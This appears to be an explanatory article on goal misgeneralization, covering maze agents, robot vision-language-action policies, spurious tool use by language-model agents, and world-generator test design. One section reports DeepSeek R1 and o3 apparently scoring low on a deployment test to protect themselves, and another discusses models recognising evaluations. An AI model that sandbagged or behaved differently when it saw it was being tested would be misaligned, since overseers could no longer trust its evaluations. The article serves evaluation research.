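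They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network followed the position of the cheese. Channels are grids of numbers that the network computes from the image. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The network can evidently locate the cheese, so failure to detect it is probably not why the agent sometimes passes it.

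If all the gem designer's test worlds put the gem far from the tower, she may conclude that her agent seeks the tower. If they all put the gem close to the agent's path, she may conclude that it seeks the gem. Either conclusion would reflect her test worlds as much as her agent, so she should vary the distances and report how the agent's choice changes with them.

### Too many keys

A proxy can be something other than a place. In the *Keys and Chests* game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest, but it earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth having. They then reversed the ratio, so that half the keys were useless.

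The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This gained it nothing, and the delay reduced the value of its reward because later reward counts for less. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as gathering as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because keys appear more often than rewards.

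Another explanation is that the agent's goal is to open chests, but it stocks up on keys because it learned in training that they are always scarce and wrongly expects this to continue. The agent's response to the game's display of collected keys, in the top right corner of the image, counts against this. It occasionally spent the rest of a rollout trying to reach those keys. An agent stocking up on keys to open chests would have no reason to pursue keys it already had, but an agent drawn to the sight of keys could easily make this mistake.

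### A yellow gem or a red line

In the fourth test, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a cue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 rollouts, leaving out those in which the only way to the gem led through the line. It appears to have learned colour rather than shape.

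Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game draws an image 512 pixels wide and shrinks it to 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made line objects disappear about half the time and gems only about 20 percent of the time. An agent with no preference at all, which went to whichever object it could see and otherwise chose evenly, would then reach the gem first in

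$$0.5+\frac{0.8-0.5}{2}=65\text{ percent}$$

of rollouts. The observed 89 percent is well above that, so the agent probably did prefer the gem, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison with 50 percent would suggest.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and used only pure colours. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents in five groups of 100 and one of 512. Within each group, they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

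The researchers tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels for every pair of objects. A competent agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and one that moved at random took 96, so they could tell from the step count whether an agent had kept its skills. In a control with one invisible object, the agent stepped on that object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it.

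The original result held for most of the first 100 agents, which preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the seed, and nearly all of them still navigated well. Someone who trained only one of these agents could have concluded with equal confidence that such agents follow colour or that they follow shape.

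The likely cause is the way computers store colour. Each point in the image has separate numbers for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can find a yellow line using only the red numbers, only the green ones, or both, for the same reward. If it relies on red, a green line is hard to detect and a yellow gem is easy, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. If it relies on green, it can detect both objects, and it presumably goes to the line because of its familiar shape.

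To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds, because the original textures favoured some colours over others. These agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they relied on the green numbers. The first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second.

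But this explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where the agents could detect the goal only from the red numbers. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. The researchers say they cannot explain why.

Some agents were odd in ways that a small study would almost certainly miss. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 512 agents behaves this way, a researcher who trains ten has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it.

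### Scores for 24 objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young) measured agents' preferences across many objects instead of testing one suspected proxy. The 12 training objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object to produce 96 more. They trained another 190 agents with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298.

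The tests added the colour green and two new shapes to make up the 24 objects. Testing every pair took 27,600 rollouts per agent, or about 8.2 million across all agents. The preference scores were 89.73 percent accurate on pairs left out of the fitting, excluding near-ties, in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is still impressive, because nothing in training required these agents to have consistent preferences among objects they had never seen together.

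On average, shape influenced the choice more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But some agents did not follow the average. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

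Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals after training on later ones. An agent that had learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred both blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature developed slowly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

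Brown and Young tried to predict all this from the training history, using a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training changes them. An object is a list $\phi$ that marks its colour and shape, and its value to the agent is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The table of numbers $S$ describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far learning about one feature carries over to another. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to reach the object. If simulated training on an object with no distractor runs to its end, it changes the starting numbers $w_0$ to

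$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi.$$

Training thus raises the goal's value until it reaches $1/\tau$. With the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698, that value is about 1.43, and the model predicts that the agent reaches a lone goal about 81 percent of the time. For a further stage of training, the calculation is repeated with the new goal, starting from where the last stage ended.

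We can use the published values of $S$ to work through the red diamond and the red cross. For simplicity, we assume the agent starts with no preferences, although the fitted model starts slightly below zero.

| Simulated training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

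After training on the red diamond, colour has a higher value than shape, and after training on the red cross, shape has a higher value than colour. The last row shows why the order matters. When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red, so training can add only another 0.83, and some of that goes to red. The cross shape ends up with about a third of the value it gets when the agent trains on the red cross alone. The value of the diamond shape hardly changes, because little in the second stage lowers it.

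The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs when Brown and Young scored it on all three outcomes, including rollouts in which the agent reached neither object. When they left out those rollouts, accuracy was 79.03 percent. This lower figure is probably the fairer one to compare with the 89.73 percent, because both concern a choice between only two objects. An agent's observed choices therefore still predict its other choices better than its training does.

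Both model figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly larger on training histories left out of the fitting. The full model reached 87.71 percent, compared with 77.28 percent for a version that used only the last goal and 87.10 percent for one that used both goals but not their order. The order of the goals therefore has a real but small effect across the whole set of agents.

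### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape, Brown and Young found that shape mattered more on average, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the answer could change with the random seed. All three teams used the same learning algorithm to train convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so the broad type of agent doesn't explain the disagreement, although the networks differed in detail.

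Object size is one likely reason. In the largest mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, a square was only two or three pixels wide in the image the agent received. An object made of one to four coloured pixels has hardly any shape to learn. Brown and Young drew each square at 16 by 16 pixels, enough for a cross to look different from a diamond.

The colours also differed. Yellow shares its red component with red and its green component with green, so an agent trained on yellow may treat either as a partial match. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each used a separate colour channel, so an agent had less overlap to exploit. The choice of shapes mattered too. In their fitted model, the cross, plus and ring each drive learning more strongly than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than both red and blue. If they had trained only on diamonds, they might well have reported that colour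 outweighs shape.

No study varies these differences one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. The differences do show that asking whether agents prefer colour or shape is too general. In the yellow-line maze, one agent usually chose a particular yellow gem over a particular red line, and changing the line to green could reverse the choice for other agents with nearly the same training.

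How much the random seed matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The gem designer wants to know about the agent she is going to use. If it walks to the tower in enough varied worlds, it is bad at fetching gems, even if a different seed would have produced a better agent. But she can't conclude that her training method generally produces agents that seek the tower. If she retrains the agent, even with the same code and the same worlds, she has to test it again.

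Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many similar training histories in their set serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over 298 agents, but less reassuring for a single case such as the red-diamond agent. That case is probably not a fluke, because the model fitted to all the agents also gives colour more weight than shape after training on a red diamond. Training another twenty red-diamond agents would test this more directly.

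## What do such tests show about current robot policies and language-model agents?

Each maze agent acquired one fixed goal in training. A kitchen robot gets a new goal with every request, so testers check whether it does what was requested. Several studies from 2026 found that leading robot policies often do not. Some carry out whatever task usually goes with the scene. Others go to where the requested object was during training, even if it is now somewhere else.

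The robots in these studies run on *vision-language-action models*, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by collecting reward, so their true goal is whatever the instruction specifies, and a proxy is anything else they could have followed to reproduce the demonstrated movements.

### Changing the words or moving the objects

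Suppose a robot has practised in two scenes, each containing a can of soup and a pack of butter. In the first scene, the soup is always on the left, the butter is at the back, and the instruction is always to pick up the soup. In the second, the butter is always on the right, and the instruction is always to pick up the butter. The robot can succeed without learning what soup looks like. It can reach left either when it recognises the first scene or when it reads the word "soup".

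A tester can keep the words and move the soup, or keep the first scene and ask for butter.

| What the robot follows | Soup moved, soup requested | First scene unchanged, butter requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | left | left |
| A place recalled from the words | left | right |
| The named object | the soup's new place | back |

If the robot reaches left after the soup has moved, it could be following either the scene or its instructions. Asking it for butter would distinguish all three possibilities.

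### Robots that follow the scene

The crudest way to change the words is to delete them, as Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They tested the policies OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 (π0's successor) on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The numbers below are success rates in percent, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks except in the last column.

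| Policy | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, "Goal" group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

The "Goal" group has ten tasks in the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image which one to do. A robot that always did the same task there would score 10 percent. In the other groups, the robot can largely infer the task from the scene, so a score of 97 percent is weak evidence that it uses the words.

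Deleting the instruction does not create a conflict, though. A robot without instructions has nothing better to go on than the scene. Fang and colleagues therefore also wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, all of them feasible, and recorded which objects the gripper touched. OpenVLA-OFT touched the object named in the new instruction in 4.7 percent of rollouts and the object from the scene's usual task in 83.6 percent. For π0.5 the figures were 30.8 and 65.6 percent. (The gripper can touch both in one rollout.)

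In 78.6 percent of rollouts, OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's usual task although the instruction specified a different one. Completing a task takes a long series of correct movements, so confusion alone doesn't explain the result. The robot may have been competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have been repeating a memorised movement, which would have worked just as well because the usual objects were still in their usual places. Only moving the objects can show whether the robot pursues them.

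The familiar object seems to attract the robot. In one group of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in that scene and kept the new instruction, much like the control with a gem and no tower. The average rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent, and the success rate rose from 20 to 40 percent. With the familiar object gone, π0 touched the named object 92.7 percent of the time, so it could evidently find and reach it. OpenVLA-OFT did so only 31.9 percent of the time, so attraction to the familiar object explains only part of its failure. Removing any object also simplifies the scene, so a stricter control would remove an unrelated object instead.

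The same problem appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and most of the demonstrations used the middle one. When the instruction named an outer cup, the robot touched the correct cup in 20 percent of trials for one and 30 percent for the other. These rates are rough because each instruction had only ten trials, but they are far below what a robot that followed the instructions would achieve.

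### Robots that follow the words to the wrong place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on six policies, using five LIBERO tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the robot was heading even if it then fumbled the object.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper where the requested object had been in 796 of 800 rollouts, and never on the object in its new position. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts.

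Then they restored the scene and asked for a different object in it, using an instruction the policy had encountered in another scene. The table shows how many times the gripper first closed at each location.

| Policy | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
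| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies mostly followed the scene, and the three π policies mostly used the words to choose a memorized location. The gripper closed first on the requested object in 2 of 1,000 rollouts. But these five tasks were unusually hard. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction across three groups of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 reached the requested target 44.6 percent of the time.

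Much of the evidence in the two studies agrees, although their titles are nearly opposite. When Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped the least and π0's dropped the most. In Zhang and colleagues' rollouts, OpenVLA-OFT always followed the scene, while π0 followed the words. Whether vision overrides language or the reverse depends partly on the policy.

π0.5 is harder to explain. In Fang and colleagues' group of tasks with alternative objects, it touched the scene's usual object in 68.8 percent of rollouts. In Zhang and colleagues' test it went to the scene's usual place in only 18 percent. One likely reason is the wording. Zhang and colleagues used instructions from training, each of which already had a place attached to it, whereas Fang and colleagues' instructions were rare or absent in training. A robot that recalls no place for an instruction may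 fall back on the scene.

The scoring method may matter too. These LIBERO scenes put the usual target at one of only two spots. If the soup and the butter had the same place in training, a robot that is asked for the butter and goes to its remembered place will touch the soup when the soup is there. Counting touched objects would then classify the robot as following the scene, although it was following the instruction.

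An attempted remedy gives further evidence that there are two separate faults. Fang and colleagues compute the robot's movement with the instruction, $a_\ell$, and without it, $a_0$, then exaggerate the difference:

$$a=a_0+\omega\,(a_\ell-a_0).$$

With $\omega=1$ the policy is unchanged, and a larger $\omega$ gives the words more influence. At $\omega=1.5$, π0.5 touched the named object in 40.5 percent of their rollouts, up from 30.8 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the method after moving a can of soup, π0.5 reached the soup only 5 times out of 50, down from 21. It usually gripped the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. Giving the words more influence helps a robot that follows the scene, but it can worsen the errors of a robot that associates the words with a place.

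*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found a similar pattern in two vision-language-action model designs. The policies responded to language and tracked objects visually, but chose the wrong movement because they used the instruction to select a memorised movement to replay.

### The same mistake with different causes

A robot that returns to where the soup used to be may be unable to find the soup, or it may find the soup and still go to the old location. Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of π0 and π0.5 to see which was happening.

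The words reach the movement-producing part of π0.5 by two routes. In the first, the image features take in the words, which helps mark where the named object is, and the movement part reads those features. In the second, the movement part reads the words directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time and repeated the test with moved objects, using a stricter count that left out cases where the object had landed on another task's training position.

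With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 rollouts. It never did so with the route through the image blocked, and did so in 64 rollouts with the direct route blocked. So π0.5 does locate the moved object, and this affects its movements even when neither route is blocked, but the direct route steers the arm toward the object's old position. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, as the gem and the tower did in training.

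For π0, neither block produced any reaches to the moved object. Other measurements also suggest that π0 does not connect the object's name with its new position. Under the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to be capable of the intended task, π0's error looks like a capability failure. π0.5's error is a better candidate for a wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues raised π0.5's success rate on a set of ten such tasks from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, without retraining, by strengthening the first route and suppressing the second. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, but there was no improvement for the barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 barely connects with the bottle. A single policy can therefore make the same mistake for different reasons with different objects.

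Distance also affects the result. In another set of scenes, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 percent of those that had moved farther. A tester who shifted objects only slightly would have concluded that π0.5 follows the named object. The robot corrects its movements when the object is close enough, so it is not just replaying them. It looks a little like the maze agent that went for the cheese or the corner depending on the distances.

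### When "red" means "down"

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested whether robots understand individual words. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up one of two objects, which the instruction identified by colour ("red" or "blue") or by position ("top" or "bottom"). The robot had seen all the objects and locations in training, but the test paired instructions with layouts in a new way. For example, the red object was now on top instead of at the bottom. The numbers are the percentage of attempts in which each policy grasped the correct object.

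| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6's score of 5 percent shows that it used the colour words but nearly always went to the opposite object. A robot that ignored the words, for example by always taking the upper object, would average about 50 percent over the two instructions. The researchers conclude that "red" had come to mean "move down", because the red object had been at the bottom in training.

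This is a shortcut from a word to a movement, and there is no need to describe it as a goal. The movement part is less certain, because "red" could have come to mean "go to the lower place" rather than "move down". Starting the arm below both objects would distinguish these two meanings, because the arm would then have to move up to reach the lower place.

Being-H0.5 favoured the upper object, which was red in this layout. π0.5 was close to chance and often stalled. The researchers hypothesize that the word and the image pulled the arm in opposite directions and cancelled out. All the scores are multiples of five, which suggests 20 trials each, and with that few trials chance alone would fairly often give results as uneven as π0.5's. Differences between the policies may also come partly from how the researchers adapted them to the task. For example, they froze GR00T-N1.6's vision and language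 components and trained only the parts that connect them to movement.

A robot can also use a cue to decide which step comes next. In training for another task, the robot always started with two burgers, packed one, and then packed the fries. When the researchers started it with a single burger, it skipped the burger and went for the fries, because it had learned to treat one burger on the table as a sign that the first step was done.

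The researchers saw memorised movements on a real arm too. They trained π0.5 to put a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket, then ran it without the mangosteen. It packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on empty air where the mangosteen used to be. In Zhang and colleagues' swaps, another object stood in the old place, so the robot might have been reaching for whatever was there. Here the place was empty. A robot trying to get the mangosteen into the basket would have had no reason to reach there, which suggests that this one was repeating a sequence of places.

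### A tag that triggers a web search

With a language-model agent, the tester can often change a single cue exactly, because the world it acts in is largely text. *Spurious Tool Use* asked the same question twice, once with an irrelevant tag and once without, and measured how much more often the agent called a tool it did not need:

$$\Delta\text{Tool}=\hat\pi(T\mid x,a)-\hat\pi(T\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ is the tag, and $\hat\pi$ is the share of calls to the tool $T$. These worlds are fully paired, since only the tag differs.

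The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that could search the web or run Python code. The researchers trained it on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where code helps, and rewarded only correct final answers. In one version, every factual question began with a marker that looked like a reference to a web index.

When the marker later appeared on school-level mathematics problems, the share of search calls rose from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. On harder problems it rose by 19.9 percentage points. For an agent trained without the marker, the rise on school-level problems was only 1.4 points, so nearly all of the effect came from training with the marker. The agent trained with the marker answered 83.0 percent of the school-level problems correctly when the marker was present and 84.4 percent when it was absent, so a tester who looked only at the answers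 would probably not have noticed the change in behavior.

Most cues that suggested code, such as the header of a programming notebook, had almost no effect when tested on factual questions after being paired with the mathematics problems in training. This is probably because the agent never got much better at the mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 percent on mathematics. The meaning of the cue also matters. When code cues were paired with the factual questions instead, they raised unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points.

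The cue could affect tool use even when the link between them in training was imperfect. The researchers varied the share of training questions with an answer-format tag that were paired with searching. The tag raised searching on the harder mathematics problems by 21.7 points when that share was 100 percent and by 11.7 points at 80 percent, but not at all at 70 percent. The researchers trained only one agent per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels made a large difference. The contrast may be partly because missing a coin reduces reward, whereas a needless search does not as long as the answer is right.

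The remedy fits this explanation. The researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The difference in search calls then fell to 0.3 points or less in all their tests, and accuracy did not drop.

This agent still answered most of the problems correctly, so it appears to have kept its original goal and learned a bad rule for choosing the means, rather than acquired a goal of searching. An agent would show evidence of a search goal if it kept looking for another way to search after the tool failed, or gave up correct answers in order to search.

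### A test that invents a motive

Researchers can also ask more ambitious questions about language-model agents, such as whether an agent protects itself. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Gerson and Aditya describe what they learned from building more than 20 test environments for such questions.

In one such test, a model takes an arithmetic test that will decide whether its developers deploy it, then reads in a file that a model scoring above 50 percent will not be deployed and will have some of its abilities removed. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that can score nearly 100 percent, scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of rollouts. It seemed to be scoring low on purpose to protect itself.

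The instructions said that the developers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded in its written reasoning that they were asking it for a low score. After Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and rewrote the file, the rate fell to 4.2 percent for R1 and from 31.6 percent to zero for OpenAI's o3. The apparent self-preservation was probably an attempt to follow unclear instructions.

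Gerson and Aditya slightly overstate their evidence when they attribute the low scores entirely to this confusion. Their edits also made the file longer and moved the threat to a less prominent place, where a model that cared about its deployment might have given it less weight. A cleaner comparison would leave the threat where it was and add one sentence asking for the highest possible score. Still, the original 60.5 percent result cannot count as evidence of self-preservation, because a model that only wanted to obey could have produced it.

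### Agents that recognise a test

Language models may recognise that they are being tested, whereas there is little reason to suspect this of a robot that grasps at empty air. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished internally between tests and ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains why this could distort results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

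Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, measured how far models' own values biased their answers and found that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of a test of the model's behaviour reduced the bias in almost all the models.

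The two findings are compatible. Knecht and colleagues looked at what models said unprompted, while *Value Leakage* added a note telling models they were being tested. The note may have worked partly as a request to be careful. Without it, few of the models in *Value Leakage* showed clear signs of recognising the test.

Paired worlds offer some protection, because an agent that recognises one version as a test will probably recognise the other, so recognition is unlikely to create a difference in its behaviour between them. But recognition can shrink a difference that exists in ordinary use, as the note did. A suspected cue that has no effect in a test the agent recognises may therefore still have one after deployment.

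## How can a world generator be prompted to build such a test?

The designer can describe her meadow to a world generator in a few sentences. The generator returns a stream of images with no underlying map, so she has to build, check and score the test from the images alone.

### How a generator draws the next frame

Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a world generator called Genie 2. A rollout starts from one image, which a text-to-image model can produce from a written description. An encoder compresses the image into a grid of numbers called a latent frame. When the agent presses a key, such as W to walk forward, a large neural network computes the next latent frame from that key press and the earlier latent frames. A decoder turns the new latent frame into a picture, and the agent chooses its next key.

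Genie 2 is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Different noise produces a different world from the same prompt. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of diffusion in which the starting frames, the actions and the noise fully determine the video. With such a generator, a tester who saves the noise and the key presses should be able to replay a rollout exactly.

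Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter say its visual memory covers about the last minute. If the agent turns away from the tower and looks back half a minute later, the model has to redraw the tower from its earlier frames. Weaker generators fail at this. In Oasis, which imitates the game Minecraft, players sometimes turned around and found themselves somewhere else, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades*.

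In a game engine, the designer could look up or change the tower's coordinates and have the program report when the agent touches the gem. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model of the scene, so it offers no list of objects to edit and no signal that the agent has touched one. The designer can only request a change in words or pictures, then check the resulting images to see whether it was made. She may also get things she didn't request. In one of Genie 2's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

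### Four ways to separate the gem from the tower

The designer can ask for a new world, edit the opening image, type a change while the agent is walking, or search for noise that produces the scene she wants. These methods differ in how much of the scene they hold fixed.

| Method | What stays the same | What may change along with the tower |
|---|---|---|
| New world from text | The rest of the prompt | Terrain, light, distances, the look of the gem |
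| Edited first image | Everything outside the edit, at the start | Whatever comes into view later |
| Typed change during the rollout | Most of what the agent has already seen | Nearby details, more so after several edits |
| Search over the noise | The starting frames and the agent's actions | Everything the generator draws afterwards |

Two newly generated worlds make a poor pair for comparison, because a difference in the agent's behaviour could come from a hill that appears in only one of them. Generating new worlds is more useful for varying the terrain and light between rollouts.

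For a close pair, editing the first image is probably the best method. Genie 4 accepts a text prompt, a reference image or both, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*. ETV Bharat's *Google Introduces Project Genie, An Interactive AI World Generating Model* (2026) describes how Project Genie, Google's web application for these models, lets users edit the image of a world before they enter it. Choromanski and colleagues similarly used edited images to set up scenes in their Veo robot simulator. The designer can also flip the whole image left to right. This swaps the positions of the gem and the tower without redrawing either, so an agent that merely tends to turn right will change its destination, while an agent that seeks the tower will not.

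Genie 3 introduced *promptable world events*, changes to the world that a user types in. They can alter the weather or add objects and characters, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using them for "what if" scenarios. The designer could let the agent start walking towards a lone gem, then add a tower on the right and see whether the agent turns towards it. But a tower appearing from nowhere is strange, and the agent might turn towards anything new, so she would need to repeat the test with a haystack in place of the tower.

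Genie 4 uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to interpret what the user types. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini adapts each prompt to the surrounding scene and keeps steering the scene between prompts. Two prompts that differ in one word may therefore differ in several ways by the time they reach the generator.

The world generator WorldPlay2 takes separate descriptions of the scene, the character and the event. DonanımHaber's *WorldPlay2, görselleri içinde özgürce dolaşabileceğiniz dünyalara dönüştürüyor* says the aim is to let a user make it rain while changing the character and surroundings as little as possible. The developers have released the code and weights, so a tester with enough computing power could run the generator on her own machines and record the exact text she entered. WorldPlay2 produces 16 frames a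 second on eight Nvidia H20 graphics cards, or about 17 on four B200s.

### Steering towards a described event

StressDream, the method that Seo and colleagues propose, searches for noise that makes a described event happen. It holds the starting frames and the robot's actions fixed. A model that understands video then watches the result $\mathbf{o}$ and answers whether it matches a description $\ell$, such as "the coffee beans spill". The score is

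$$C(\mathbf{o};\ell)=\log p(\text{yes}\mid\mathbf{o},\ell)-\log p(\text{no}\mid\mathbf{o},\ell).$$

The method repeatedly adjusts the noise in the direction that raises this score, over 10 steps for a robot arm and 20 for driving.

Without further limits, the search tends to find noise unlike the noise used to train the generator, and the resulting videos are implausible. StressDream therefore also penalises noise that does not look random. In the driving model, the noise is a vector of 921,600 numbers. Random vectors of this kind nearly always have a Euclidean norm close to $\sqrt{921{,}600}=960$, so the method keeps the norm near that value. It also penalises noticeable spatial patterns and correlations between the numbers.

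Seo and colleagues tested the method on robot-arm recordings that had ended in failure, and people judged the generated videos. Steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the videos from 54 to 94 percent. Steering also seems to be limited by what the generator has learned. The researchers could make the generator show coffee beans spilling from an open bag but not from a closed one, and they could not get a driving model to show a collision unless it had trained on collisions.

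The gem designer could use this kind of search to set up the scene. While the agent stands still, she would search for noise that puts a gem in the meadow and a tower on the far ridge, and then let the agent act. She should not search for "the walker goes to the tower", because StressDream keeps the actions fixed and searches for different consequences of them, and she wants to know which actions the agent will choose.

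Steering also can't show how common an outcome is. One of Seo and colleagues' experiments used a simulated car that turned the wrong way at each step with probability 0.2. They counted a planned drive as dangerous if any sequence of wrong turns could take the car into a forbidden circle. A drive counts whether it would take one particular wrong turn to reach the circle or ten, although the chance of ten particular wrong turns is only $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. This is a sensible way to find out what could go wrong, but it treats likely and extremely unlikely accidents alike.

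Suppose a spill occurs in 1 of every 1,000 videos made from random noise, and in 940 of every 1,000 when a search chooses the noise to produce spills. The 940 measures how well the search works. To calculate from it how often random noise produces a spill, the tester would need to know how much more often the search picks each noise pattern than chance would, and the search doesn't provide that. The tester therefore has to draw noise at random and count the spills. Seo and colleagues say current models take several minutes per video. At three minutes each, 1,000 videos would take 50 hours and show one spill on average.

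The designer can make the same mistake without any special software. If she keeps generating meadows until the agent walks to a tower, she has shown only that it sometimes does so. To calculate the likelihood ratios that identify a goal, she needs worlds that she chose without regard to where the agent went.

### What Google DeepMind has tried with SIMA

Besides the forest with the red and blue doors, Parker-Holder and colleagues put the instruction-following agent SIMA in a cave with three archways. In separate rollouts, they told it to go up the stairs, to go where the plants were, and to go to the middle door. The first two instructions identify an archway by what lies beyond it, and the third by its position. Moving the plants behind a different archway would make this a small test of what SIMA follows. They also inspected the generator by telling SIMA to turn around or to go behind a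 house.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter later gave SIMA several goals in each of a number of Genie 3 worlds, but reported no success rates. Genie 3 received SIMA's navigation actions but not its goal. If a generator received the goal, it could show the agent succeeding regardless of the agent's actions. One robotics experiment with Genie 4 lacks this separation. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest language model, writes a plan for the task, and Google DeepMind says the steps go to Genie 4 as captions while it generates the scene. If a caption describes a robot picking up a red piece, the video may show that because of the caption, so this setup cannot reveal a policy's goal.

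The stated time limits also restrict which tests are possible. In January 2026, Project Genie gave Genie 3 users 60 seconds per world. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* puts the new limit at three minutes, but the published figures for Genie 4 conflict. Google DeepMind's page gives "a few minutes", and The Indian Express reported two minutes of consistency. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported in November that the official model page gave about one minute of continuous use.

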